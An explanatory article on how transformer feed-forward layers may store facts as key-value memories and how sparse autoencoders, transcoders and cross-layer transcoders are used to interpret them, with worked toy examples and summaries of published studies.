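# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders as tools for reading feed-forward memories in language models

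## The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given "Paris is in the country of", a good model continues with "France". It doesn't look the answer up in a database, so the fact must be stored somewhere in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Almost all current language models are transformers, and about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, or MLPs. Many researchers think that these layers store much of what a model can recall, and that each layer works as a memory in which keys match patterns in the input and values supply what the layer adds in response.

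The units of this memory are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers train auxiliary networks, called sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to re-express such a layer through a larger set of units, called features, hoping that each feature has a single meaning. Whether these networks recover what the layer stores depends partly on how the layer represents a stored item, and there are two accounts of that.

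### The transformer block and its feed-forward layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers (768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019). The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each of which has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "of" can take in something about "Paris". The feed-forward layer works on every position separately and applies the same weights at each. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Both compute a new vector of the same length and add it:

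h(new) = h(old) + attention output + feed-forward output

The running sum *h* is the residual stream. After the last block, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing *h* with a vector stored for that token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because *h* is a sum, one can work out which tokens' scores any single contribution raises or lowers, ignoring the rescaling steps (layer normalisation) that most models apply along the way.

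The feed-forward layer is itself a sum. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has numbers. Neuron *i* has a key kᵢ, which is its list of input weights, and a value vᵢ, which is a fixed output vector. The neuron takes the dot product of the input *x* with its key, a number that is large when the two point the same way. A nonlinear function *f* then gives the neuron's activation. In older models *f* is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The layer multiplies each value by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the rows of a matrix V, and without the bias terms:

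FF(x) = f(xK)V = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Most current models use a gated version. Each neuron there has a second list of input weights, gᵢ, and its activation is the product of two readings of the input:

FF(x) = Σᵢ (x · gᵢ) Swish(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, near zero for strongly negative numbers and close to the identity for large positive ones. The gate changes when a neuron is active and by how much. It also allows sizeable negative activations, which make the layer subtract the value instead of adding it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron still adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) accordingly apply the key-value reading to gated layers without further change in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*.

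### Reading one neuron at a time

The current key-value reading of feed-forward layers comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They began with an older design, the neural memory, which compares an input with a list of keys, turns the matches into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted sum of the values. A feed-forward layer performs the same operation, except that its weights need not add up to one. This resemblance does not show what a trained layer stores, so they examined a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model has 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer and 65,536 in all.

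For the keys, they sampled ten neurons per layer. They ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model and kept the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 on, the prefixes more often shared a subject, such as television shows, without sharing words. In a separate test on 1,600 neurons, deleting the last word of a prefix changed activations less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with this difference.

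Geva and colleagues treated each value vector as though it were the final state of the residual stream and used it to rank the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the next word in the text that most activated the neuron. Up to layer 10 it almost never was. In higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. This is well above chance but far too low for a memory in which each key retrieves its proper continuation. Part of the shortfall may come from the method, which assumes that all layers write in the coordinates of the final one, an assumption Geva and colleagues call naive.

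The layer's output also rarely depends on one neuron. On 4,000 texts not seen in training, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at a time, which is at least hundreds of neurons. In at least 68% of the texts, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. The 2020 results therefore support the idea that keys detect patterns much better than the idea that the layer looks up individual answers.

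In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) dropped the idea that a value stands for the next word. Annotators looked at the 30 tokens that each value raises most and marked any theme shared by at least four of them. One value in GPT-2 raised "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The annotators could assign 55.1% of the top tokens to a theme in the WikiText model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 22.7% and 16% for random vectors with matching statistics. The output of a whole layer was harder to read than its parts. Excluding themes of punctuation and common function words, the annotators could assign only 19.7% of its top tokens to a theme in the WikiText model and 11.8% in GPT-2.

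In the same work, Geva and colleagues examined how these contributions determine a prediction. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, a few strongly active neurons had usually pushed it up. When a token lost first place, the average push on it was close to zero, which suggests that other tokens had overtaken it. Changing the activations by hand also had the expected effect. The researchers picked ten values that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at a high level. The share of toxic continuations on a set of provocative prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but prediction became somewhat worse, as perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text) rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

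These findings are about themes, though, and neither paper tested whether a particular neuron stores a particular fact. A fact in this sense links a subject to an object through a relation, which a value does not do just by making the names of drinks more likely. The 2022 paper also leaves open the possibility that values take on new meanings in combination.

### Reading the layer as a whole

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did start from facts, and they reached a different conclusion. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They ran each prompt normally, then with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, then with the noise but with one internal vector reset to its value from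 the normal run. If the reset brings back the right answer, that vector must carry information that matters for the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Resetting the residual stream at the subject's last token in one middle layer restored 8.7 points. At that token, resetting ten neighbouring feed-forward layers together restored up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. When Meng and colleagues reset the output of only one feed-forward layer, the effect was generally negligible, so the recall seems to build up over several layers.

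Meng and colleagues hypothesize that the middle layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and output a vector that encodes the subject's properties. Attention in later layers then carries the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They treat the memory as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. In their terms, when the layer processes "Space Needle", the key *a* is the list of all its neuron activations, and the value *m* is the output it should give. These vectors belong to the whole layer, whereas a key and a value in the earlier sense belong to one neuron.

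A single matrix W can store many such pairs. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, a teaching page from David Bau's research group, give the construction. Each pair contributes the matrix maᵀ, whose entries are all the products of a number in *m* with a number in *a*, and W is the sum of these matrices:

W = m₁a₁ᵀ + m₂a₂ᵀ + … + mₙaₙᵀ

If the activation vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying W by a₁ gives exactly m₁, because every other term contains a dot product that is zero. If they overlap, this sum mixes up the pairs, but a different W still recalls every pair exactly as long as no activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. That condition always fails when there are more vectors than entries in each vector. The W with the smallest total squared error then generally gives only approximate recall. The second weight matrix of a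 feed-forward layer, which holds the neurons' values, is in the right position to serve as W.

Meng and colleagues tested this by writing new facts into the matrix. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), finds the activation vector a′ for a subject by averaging over 50 short random lead-ins that end with the subject's name. An optimisation then searches for an output m′ that makes the model give the new object. The method finally changes W so that a′ yields m′ while the stored pairs shift as little as possible:

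W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹a′)ᵀ, where Λ = (m′ − Wa′) / ((C⁻¹a′)ᵀa′)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. C is the sum of aaᵀ over the activation vectors a already in use, estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse steers the change away from directions that other text uses heavily. The correction has rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row, but it generally changes the values of many neurons.

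They tested the edit on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. The edited model preferred the false object in 100.0% of cases with the original wording and in 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true object in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Another method, which altered a few neurons selected because they seemed to hold the fact, made the model prefer the false object in 28.7% of cases with the original wording, compared with 22.2% before editing. That result does not settle whether facts can be found in single neurons, because later attempts used better tools.

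ROME's success also does not show that training stored the original fact in the same way, only that a key-value pair can be written into the matrix. Kowshik and Feucht report a reply by Hase and colleagues, who found that the noise experiment does not indicate which layer is best to edit, and that edits can work in layers other than the one where the fact appears to be. ROME's edits apply in only one direction, so editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

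On the companion website, Meng and colleagues describe their view of memory as linear, as opposed to an individual-neuron view. The arithmetic is the same in both views, because multiplying W by the activations gives the sum over neurons in the formula above. The views differ on what counts as one stored item, so they lead to different expectations about a fact.

If individual neurons store facts, one neuron should be active when the prompt is about where Paris is, and its value vector should make "France" more likely. Switching it off should remove that fact and spare most others. A good transcoder feature for the fact would then be little more than a copy of the neuron. If the whole layer stores facts as pairs of vectors, "Paris" produces a characteristic combination of activations, and many of the same neurons take part in the combinations for other cities. Switching off one neuron should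 slightly disturb many facts and delete none. A feature could still be useful here because it could respond to the whole combination, but it might well represent Paris rather than the fact that Paris is in France. The model often processes the subject before it has read which relation the prompt is about, so the layer's output would have to include the country along with other facts about Paris, such as its river and mayor.

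### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Geva's annotators had already found more than three patterns per neuron, and these were often related. One neuron in layer 5 responded to texts ending in "press", whether the word referred to pushing a button or to journalists, and also to texts about news and the press. Other neurons respond to patterns that seem much less related. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web server requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Knowing that one is active tells an observer little about the input, and its value has to serve several purposes at once.

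A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between these directions causes some interference, which stays tolerable as long as few concepts are present at a time. Text meets this condition because any given sentence is unrelated to most of what a model has learned. This sparsity also gives researchers some hope of recovering the concepts from the activations.

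Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid polysemantic neurons by training models in which neurons could not represent features in combination, in the extreme case by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons remained polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but must guess among three tokens for the other inputs, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always chooses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to train the model normally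 and separate its features afterwards, so they turned to sparse autoencoders.

Early results on neurons encouraged that choice. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project of the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, cites both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* to dispute the conclusions people drew from them. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in a current open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single dominant role, though some are polysemantic.

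Facts are the harder case for this more optimistic view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But they also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because interference there would be too noisy. Linsefors therefore has to address how a model can hold more facts than it has neurons. Individual neurons can have clear meanings even when facts are spread over many of them. For example, if one neuron stands for "European capital" and another for "French", both are easy to interpret, but neither alone stores the fact that Paris is the capital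 of France.

### A layer with three subjects

A layer small enough to work out by hand shows what it means for a fact to belong to no neuron. The inputs are three subjects, A = (1,0,0), B = (0,1,0) and C = (0,0,1). There are three ReLU neurons. Their keys are (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), and their values are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). For subject A the dot products with the three keys are 1, 1 and 0, so the first two neurons are active and the layer returns (1,0,0) + (0,1,0) = (1,1,0). The other subjects work the same way:

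| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1,1,0) |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0,1,1) |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1,0,1) |

Each output represents what the model recalls about the subject. Each subject activates two neurons, and each neuron responds to two subjects. If neuron 1 is active, an observer can conclude only that the subject is A or C. Switching neuron 1 off changes the output for A to (0,1,0) and the output for C to (0,0,1), which damages both facts without fully erasing either.

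ROME's formula edits this layer without error. Suppose an editor wants to change the output for A by a vector *δ* and leave the outputs for B and C unchanged. The formula adds ½*δ* to the values of neurons 1 and 2 and subtracts ½*δ* from the value of neuron 3. Subject A activates neurons 1 and 2, so its output changes by *δ*. Subjects B and C each activate neuron 3 and one of the other two, so the two changes cancel. Neuron 3's value has to change even though A does not activate it.

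Sharing neurons lets a layer form many more distinct combinations than it has neurons. A layer of 4,096 neurons has more than eight million different pairs. The number of facts it can recall exactly does not grow at that rate, because a matrix can map at most 4,096 independent activation vectors to arbitrarily chosen outputs. Beyond that number, the stored facts begin to constrain one another. The small layer has a neuron for every subject but still shares them, so a fact can spread over several neurons even without superposition. A transcoder could match every output in the table using a separate feature for each of the three subjects, although no neuron in the layer is dedicated to a single subject.

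## How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

In the three-subject layer, anyone who knows the inputs can write down one feature per subject. Nobody has such a list for a real layer, so researchers train a second network to find the features. They run a trained language model on a large amount of text, record vectors from inside it, and train the second network on those vectors, leaving the language model unchanged. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are both second networks of this kind, with the same structure but trained to predict different things.

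### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector *u* from inside the model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions. Feature *i* has an encoder direction eᵢ, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it contributes to the sum:

zᵢ = ReLU(u · eᵢ + bᵢ)

û = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

The number bᵢ and the vector c are biases, which training sets along with the directions. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give a hypothetical example. At the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might rebuild the model's vector from a feature for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports. Nobody specifies these features in advance. Training only reduces a loss with two terms:

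Loss = ‖u − û‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations, weighted by the constant λ. An SAE usually has many more features than *u* has numbers, so without the penalty it could copy *u* number by number, and we would learn nothing from the features. The penalty favours directions that recur in the data, because one such direction can replace many numbers. An SAE could still lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate, so researchers often keep every decoder direction at length one.

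When there are more features than numbers in *u*, infinitely many combinations of activations give the same vector, and only the sparsity requirement narrows them down. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it is a weak method for this problem. A stronger algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot read, whereas an SAE does roughly the same kind of computation as a feed-forward layer. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They left open whether models are in some sense made of features or features are just a convenient description.

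### Three places to train one

Researchers can train an SAE at three points in or after a feed-forward layer, and the choice affects what they can learn from the features about the layer's memory.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the neuron activations inside the layer. Each decoder direction is then a pattern of neurons that tend to be active together, and multiplying the pattern by the neurons' values shows what it adds to the residual stream. This choice fits the view that a layer stores facts as pairs of vectors, since ROME treats the list of neuron activations as the key. In the three-subject layer, subject A produces the activations (1,1,0). A feature with encoder (½,½,−½) and decoder (1,1,0) has an activation of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. The same three encoder numbers appeared in ROME's edit of subject A, because both tasks need a direction that responds to A's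 activations and ignores those of B and C. Such a feature does not show which inputs produce the pattern. Finding them requires going back through the key and nonlinearity of every neuron involved.

An SAE on the layer's output breaks down the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Its features are comparable to values. They give no direct information about keys, because the SAE does not receive the layer's input.

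The residual stream after the layer also contains that output, but mixed with the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. In the small example, the input (1,0,0) already identifies subject A, so an SAE on the residual stream could have a feature for A even if the feed-forward layer contributed nothing. A feature for France that is active at the end of "Paris is in the country of" shows that the information has arrived by that point, but not which layer retrieved it. Many published SAEs are trained on the residual stream, including all those that Alibaba's Qwen team released with *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

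*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also found that reconstruction errors consistently worsen predictions more in the residual stream than in attention or feed-forward outputs. It measured this by replacing vectors in Google's Gemma 3 models with their SAE reconstructions and checking how much worse the models predicted text. The SAEs missed a similar share of the variance at all three locations. A likely reason for the difference is that an error in the residual stream affects everything that later layers read.

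### Keeping most features inactive

The L1 penalty also makes feature activations too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose *u* contains a single direction of length one at strength *s*. The SAE then minimises (s − z)² + λz, which gives z = s − λ/2. The activation is too small by λ/2, and if *s* is smaller than λ/2, it is zero. Most newer designs avoid shrinkage by determining which features are active separately from how strongly they are active.

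*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) uses TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. This fixes L0, the average number of active features per token, in advance, so training doesn't need a sparsity penalty. The SAEs in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), for example, use squared error as their only loss.

JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold θᵢ. An activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. If four features have the values 5, 2, 0.4 and −1 before this step, ReLU leaves three of them active, TopK with k = 1 leaves only the first, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 leaves the first two. The loss penalises the number of active features and ignores their size:

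Loss = ‖u − û‖² + λ · (number of active features)

The number of active features, called L0, changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Researchers therefore substitute an approximate gradient near each threshold. McDougall and colleagues penalize the squared difference between L0 and a target value, which makes it easier to aim for a particular L0.

A fixed *k* allows a comma as many features as the last word of a complicated sentence. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) therefore pick the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and their SAEs use a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Someone running the SAE on a single text has no such batch, so they need thresholds instead. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026) found that the usual way of estimating these thresholds sets them too high, especially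 for rare features, which would presumably include a feature for one city's country.

Some features stop activating entirely during training, and researchers call these dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly, while Gao and colleagues added a small extra loss that brings them back into use. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, 41.2% of JumpReLU features were dead, against about 3% for the TopK methods. JumpReLU also ended up with 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for TopK. McDougall and colleagues, however, prefer JumpReLU, which they consider slightly better than the alternatives. The ranking seems to depend a good deal on the model and on how carefully researchers tune the training.

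### The transcoder

An SAE on a feed-forward layer's output receives the finished vector and only has to rebuild it. Its task would be the same if the layer had computed that vector in some entirely different way. A transcoder receives the layer's input *x* and has to predict the output:

TC(x) = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ, where zᵢ = ReLU(x · eᵢ + bᵢ)

Loss = ‖FF(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The central difference between the two tools is that an SAE describes what a vector contains, while a transcoder models the computation that produced it. Others had suggested transcoders, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study them in detail.

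Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They then replaced the original layer with the transcoder, or the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction. At the same L0, the transcoders harmed prediction no more than the SAEs did, and often less, but the learning rate had been chosen with transcoders in mind, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) later reported in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that transcoder features were also easier to interpret.

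Apart from the biases, a transcoder has the same formula as an ungated feed-forward layer, Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ. It is in effect a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. Each feature is therefore a key-value pair, with the encoder direction as the key and the decoder direction as the value. A gated neuron, however, has two lists of input weights, while a feature has only one. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that a strongly active gated neuron responds mainly to the sum of its two lists or to their difference, depending on the sign of its activation. The sum and the difference can each serve as a single key.

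Researchers can read a feature's key as Geva's annotators did, by collecting the texts that activate it most. Dunefsky and colleagues add a method that needs no text, taking the dot product of the encoder direction with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary to get each token's direct effect on the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it appears to respond to Eastern European surnames. The method is less informative in later layers, where a key may respond mostly to information that attention or other layers have added.

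To interpret a feature's value, one can compare its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens, as Geva and colleagues did for neurons. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, combine this comparison with the texts that activate the feature most. In Qwen3-14B, they find features for "accountant" that are active after "Someone who handles financial records is", before the model writes the article "an". Setting these features to zero makes "an" less likely, which is evidence that the label describes something the model uses.

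A key-value pair can also implement a rule. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues found features in one of its later layers whose keys respond to years in a certain range and whose values make later years more likely. A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance on such prompts, and it took many more neurons to recover the same amount. One of the 24 features that varied most across the prompts made every year more likely by a similar amount, and the transcoder did better without it.

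A feature can also represent a country without appearing to. Meng and colleagues suppose that the model recalls the country at the word "Paris" and that attention transfers it later. If so, comparing the value directly with the vocabulary may not show that it raises "France", because attention may transform the value before it reaches the output.

### Equal outputs from different steps

The layer from the previous section needs two active neurons for each subject, but a transcoder can reproduce its output with one active feature. This transcoder has three features, with encoders (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), decoders (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), and no biases. For subject A, only the first feature is active, at strength 1, and the output is (1,1,0), as in the layer. B and C work in the same way. If the training data contain only these three subjects, the reconstruction error is zero.

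The input (1,−1,0) is not one of the subjects. Its dot products with the layer's three keys are 1, 0 and −1, so only the first neuron is active and the layer returns (1,0,0). In the transcoder, the first feature is still active at strength 1 and the negative second coordinate only keeps the second feature off, so the transcoder returns (1,1,0). The transcoder doesn't reproduce the cancellation in the layer, where the negative second coordinate offsets the first coordinate's contribution to neuron 2.

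A transcoder can therefore match the layer's outputs on the training data without sharing its mechanism. This does not matter to someone who only wants to know what the layer returns for each subject. But switching off the transcoder's first feature removes the output for A and leaves B and C intact, whereas switching off any neuron in the layer damages the outputs for two subjects. A researcher who looked only at the transcoder could wrongly conclude that the layer stores each fact in a separate unit.

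In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call how well the steps match "mechanistic faithfulness". They test it by disturbing both networks and comparing the responses. The input (1,−1,0) is a small test of this kind. More varied training data would also help, because a few inputs like this one would give this transcoder a nonzero error. But in a real model, training covers only the vectors that ordinary text produces.

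### Skip transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

With only *k* features active, a transcoder can change its output in at most *k* directions when the input changes slightly. A feed-forward layer with hundreds of active neurons can respond in many more. Paulo and colleagues therefore add a matrix S that acts on the input directly:

TC(x) = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + Sx

A skip transcoder is a transcoder with an extra matrix added. In the smallest Pythia model tested, with 32 active features, replacing the feed-forward layer with an ordinary transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 0.73% for a skip transcoder. McDougall and colleagues also found that the extra matrix lowered reconstruction errors in Gemma 3.

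For reading a memory, this improvement has a price, because the matrix is always on and has no keys. In the three-subject layer, a matrix that sends A to (1,1,0), B to (0,1,1) and C to (1,0,1) reproduces every output with no features at all:

| Input | Layer | Transcoder | Matrix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1,0,0) | (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) |
| B = (0,1,0) | (0,1,1) | (0,1,1) | (0,1,1) |
| C = (0,0,1) | (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) |
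| (1,−1,0) | (1,0,0) | (1,1,0) | (1,0,−1) |

A single matrix could not do this for every subject, because a real layer handles far more subjects than its input has dimensions. But it could still reproduce part of what the layer recalls, and that part would not appear in any feature.

Recall also seems to build up over several layers, as Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. Separate transcoders for those layers may then contain near-copies of the same feature. Ameisen and colleagues address this with the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up the contributions of all features at that layer or before it:

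ŷ(ℓ) = Σ(m ≤ ℓ) Σᵢ zᵢ(m) dᵢ(m→ℓ)

Here zᵢ(m) is the activation of feature *i* at layer *m*, and dᵢ(m→ℓ) is what it writes to layer ℓ. In key-value terms, a feature has one key and several values. This requires many more decoder matrices, with a 36-layer model needing 666 instead of 36.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model. They then used a transcoder to replace all the model's feed-forward layers at once, and called the result a replacement model. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure might well be higher on easy text.

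A cross-layer transcoder can also omit steps of the model's computation, because its features can write to later layers. If layer 10 uses an intermediate result from layer 5, a layer 5 feature in the transcoder could write layer 10's contribution directly, and the transcoder's description would leave out the second step. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* reports this in a toy model.

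Zhuo and colleagues measured the reconstruction error of cross-layer transcoders in Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. With ten active features per layer, the reconstruction missed about 5–12% of the variance in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Their own method selects 360 active features across the whole model, without fixing the number per layer. Layer 16 then gets about 14 features on average and the last layer fewer than one, but the average error falls only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%. The middle layers remain the hardest to reconstruct, and Meng and colleagues located the recall of facts in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two models are different, and these figures don't show what the missing variance contains. Still, failing to find a feature for a fact in one of these layers would be weak evidence that the layer does not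 store it.

### How one feature acts on another

Transcoders were meant above all for tracing how a model computes something over several layers. Take feature *i* in one layer and feature *j* in a later layer at the same token. When feature *j* is active, its activation is x′ · eⱼ + bⱼ, where x′ is the input to the later layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, x′ contains everything that earlier layers have added, including the term zᵢdᵢ from feature *i*. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so feature *i* contributes:

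zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The factor dᵢ · eⱼ measures how well the earlier feature's value matches the later feature's key. It depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every text, while the activation zᵢ varies with the input. The formula assumes that the transcoder reproduces the earlier layer well, and it treats the rescaling by layer normalisation as constant.

Suppose a later layer has a feature with the encoder (0,1,−1). Its dot products with the three decoders in the small example are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Through the transcoder, subject A raises this feature, B has no effect and C lowers it. If the feature for A is active at strength 2, it contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the later feature.

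SAEs do not allow this separation. The neurons of a feed-forward layer lie between an SAE feature before the layer and one after it, so the effect of the first feature on the second depends on which neurons the input activates. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text may show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always do. With transcoders, the dot products give a first answer for all inputs at once.

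To test how much they could learn from the connections, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to interpret features of GPT-2 small without reading any of the texts that activate them. One feature in layer 8 had connections from earlier features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". They then looked at the texts that activated it most and found semicolons in citations like this one.

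A fact usually has to travel between tokens as well, from "Paris" to the end of the prompt. If an attention head with weight *s* moves information from one token to the other and transforms it with a matrix W, the contribution becomes:

s × zᵢ × (eⱼ · Wdᵢ)

The last factor is again the same for every input, but the attention weight *s* varies with the input. The method takes *s* as given, so it can show that a head carried information about the country from "Paris" to the final token, but not why the head attended to "Paris".

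Strong connections in the weights can also mislead, because interference gives many pairs of unrelated features a nonzero dot product, including pairs that may never be active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues found that this interference often makes the weights hard to interpret by themselves. They mostly study attribution graphs, which include only the features active on one prompt.

### Dictionaries that anyone can use

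Training a dictionary for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power, so most researchers rely on published ones. The set for Gemma 3 has more than a trillion trained parameters in total and was the largest such release from an AI company when it appeared, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five sizes of the model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For a few settings, it includes several dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point, so researchers can check whether a feature turns up again in a second training run.

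SAEs are available for a wider range of models. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, and Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* adds two of Meta's models. Neuronpedia, a website where users can look up features and the texts that activate them, also lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. For feed-forward memories the open transcoders are the more useful tools, since they model the layer itself. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the website's blog, announced the last entry in this table:

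| Model | Kind of transcoder | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | One per layer, with or without a skip matrix | McDougall and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | Cross-layer | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | One per layer, 163,840 features each | Hanna and Ameisen |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer, released in November 2026 | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | One per layer, with a skip matrix | Paulo and colleagues |
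| Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma | Cross-layer | Neuronpedia |

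## Other ways to split a feed-forward layer into readable parts

A transcoder replaces the layer, and its features may not correspond to anything inside the original. Other methods start from the layer's own neurons or weights, which makes them less likely to find structure that the layer doesn't have. Most tests of these methods concern concepts or grammar, so there is still little direct evidence that they are useful for reading stored facts.

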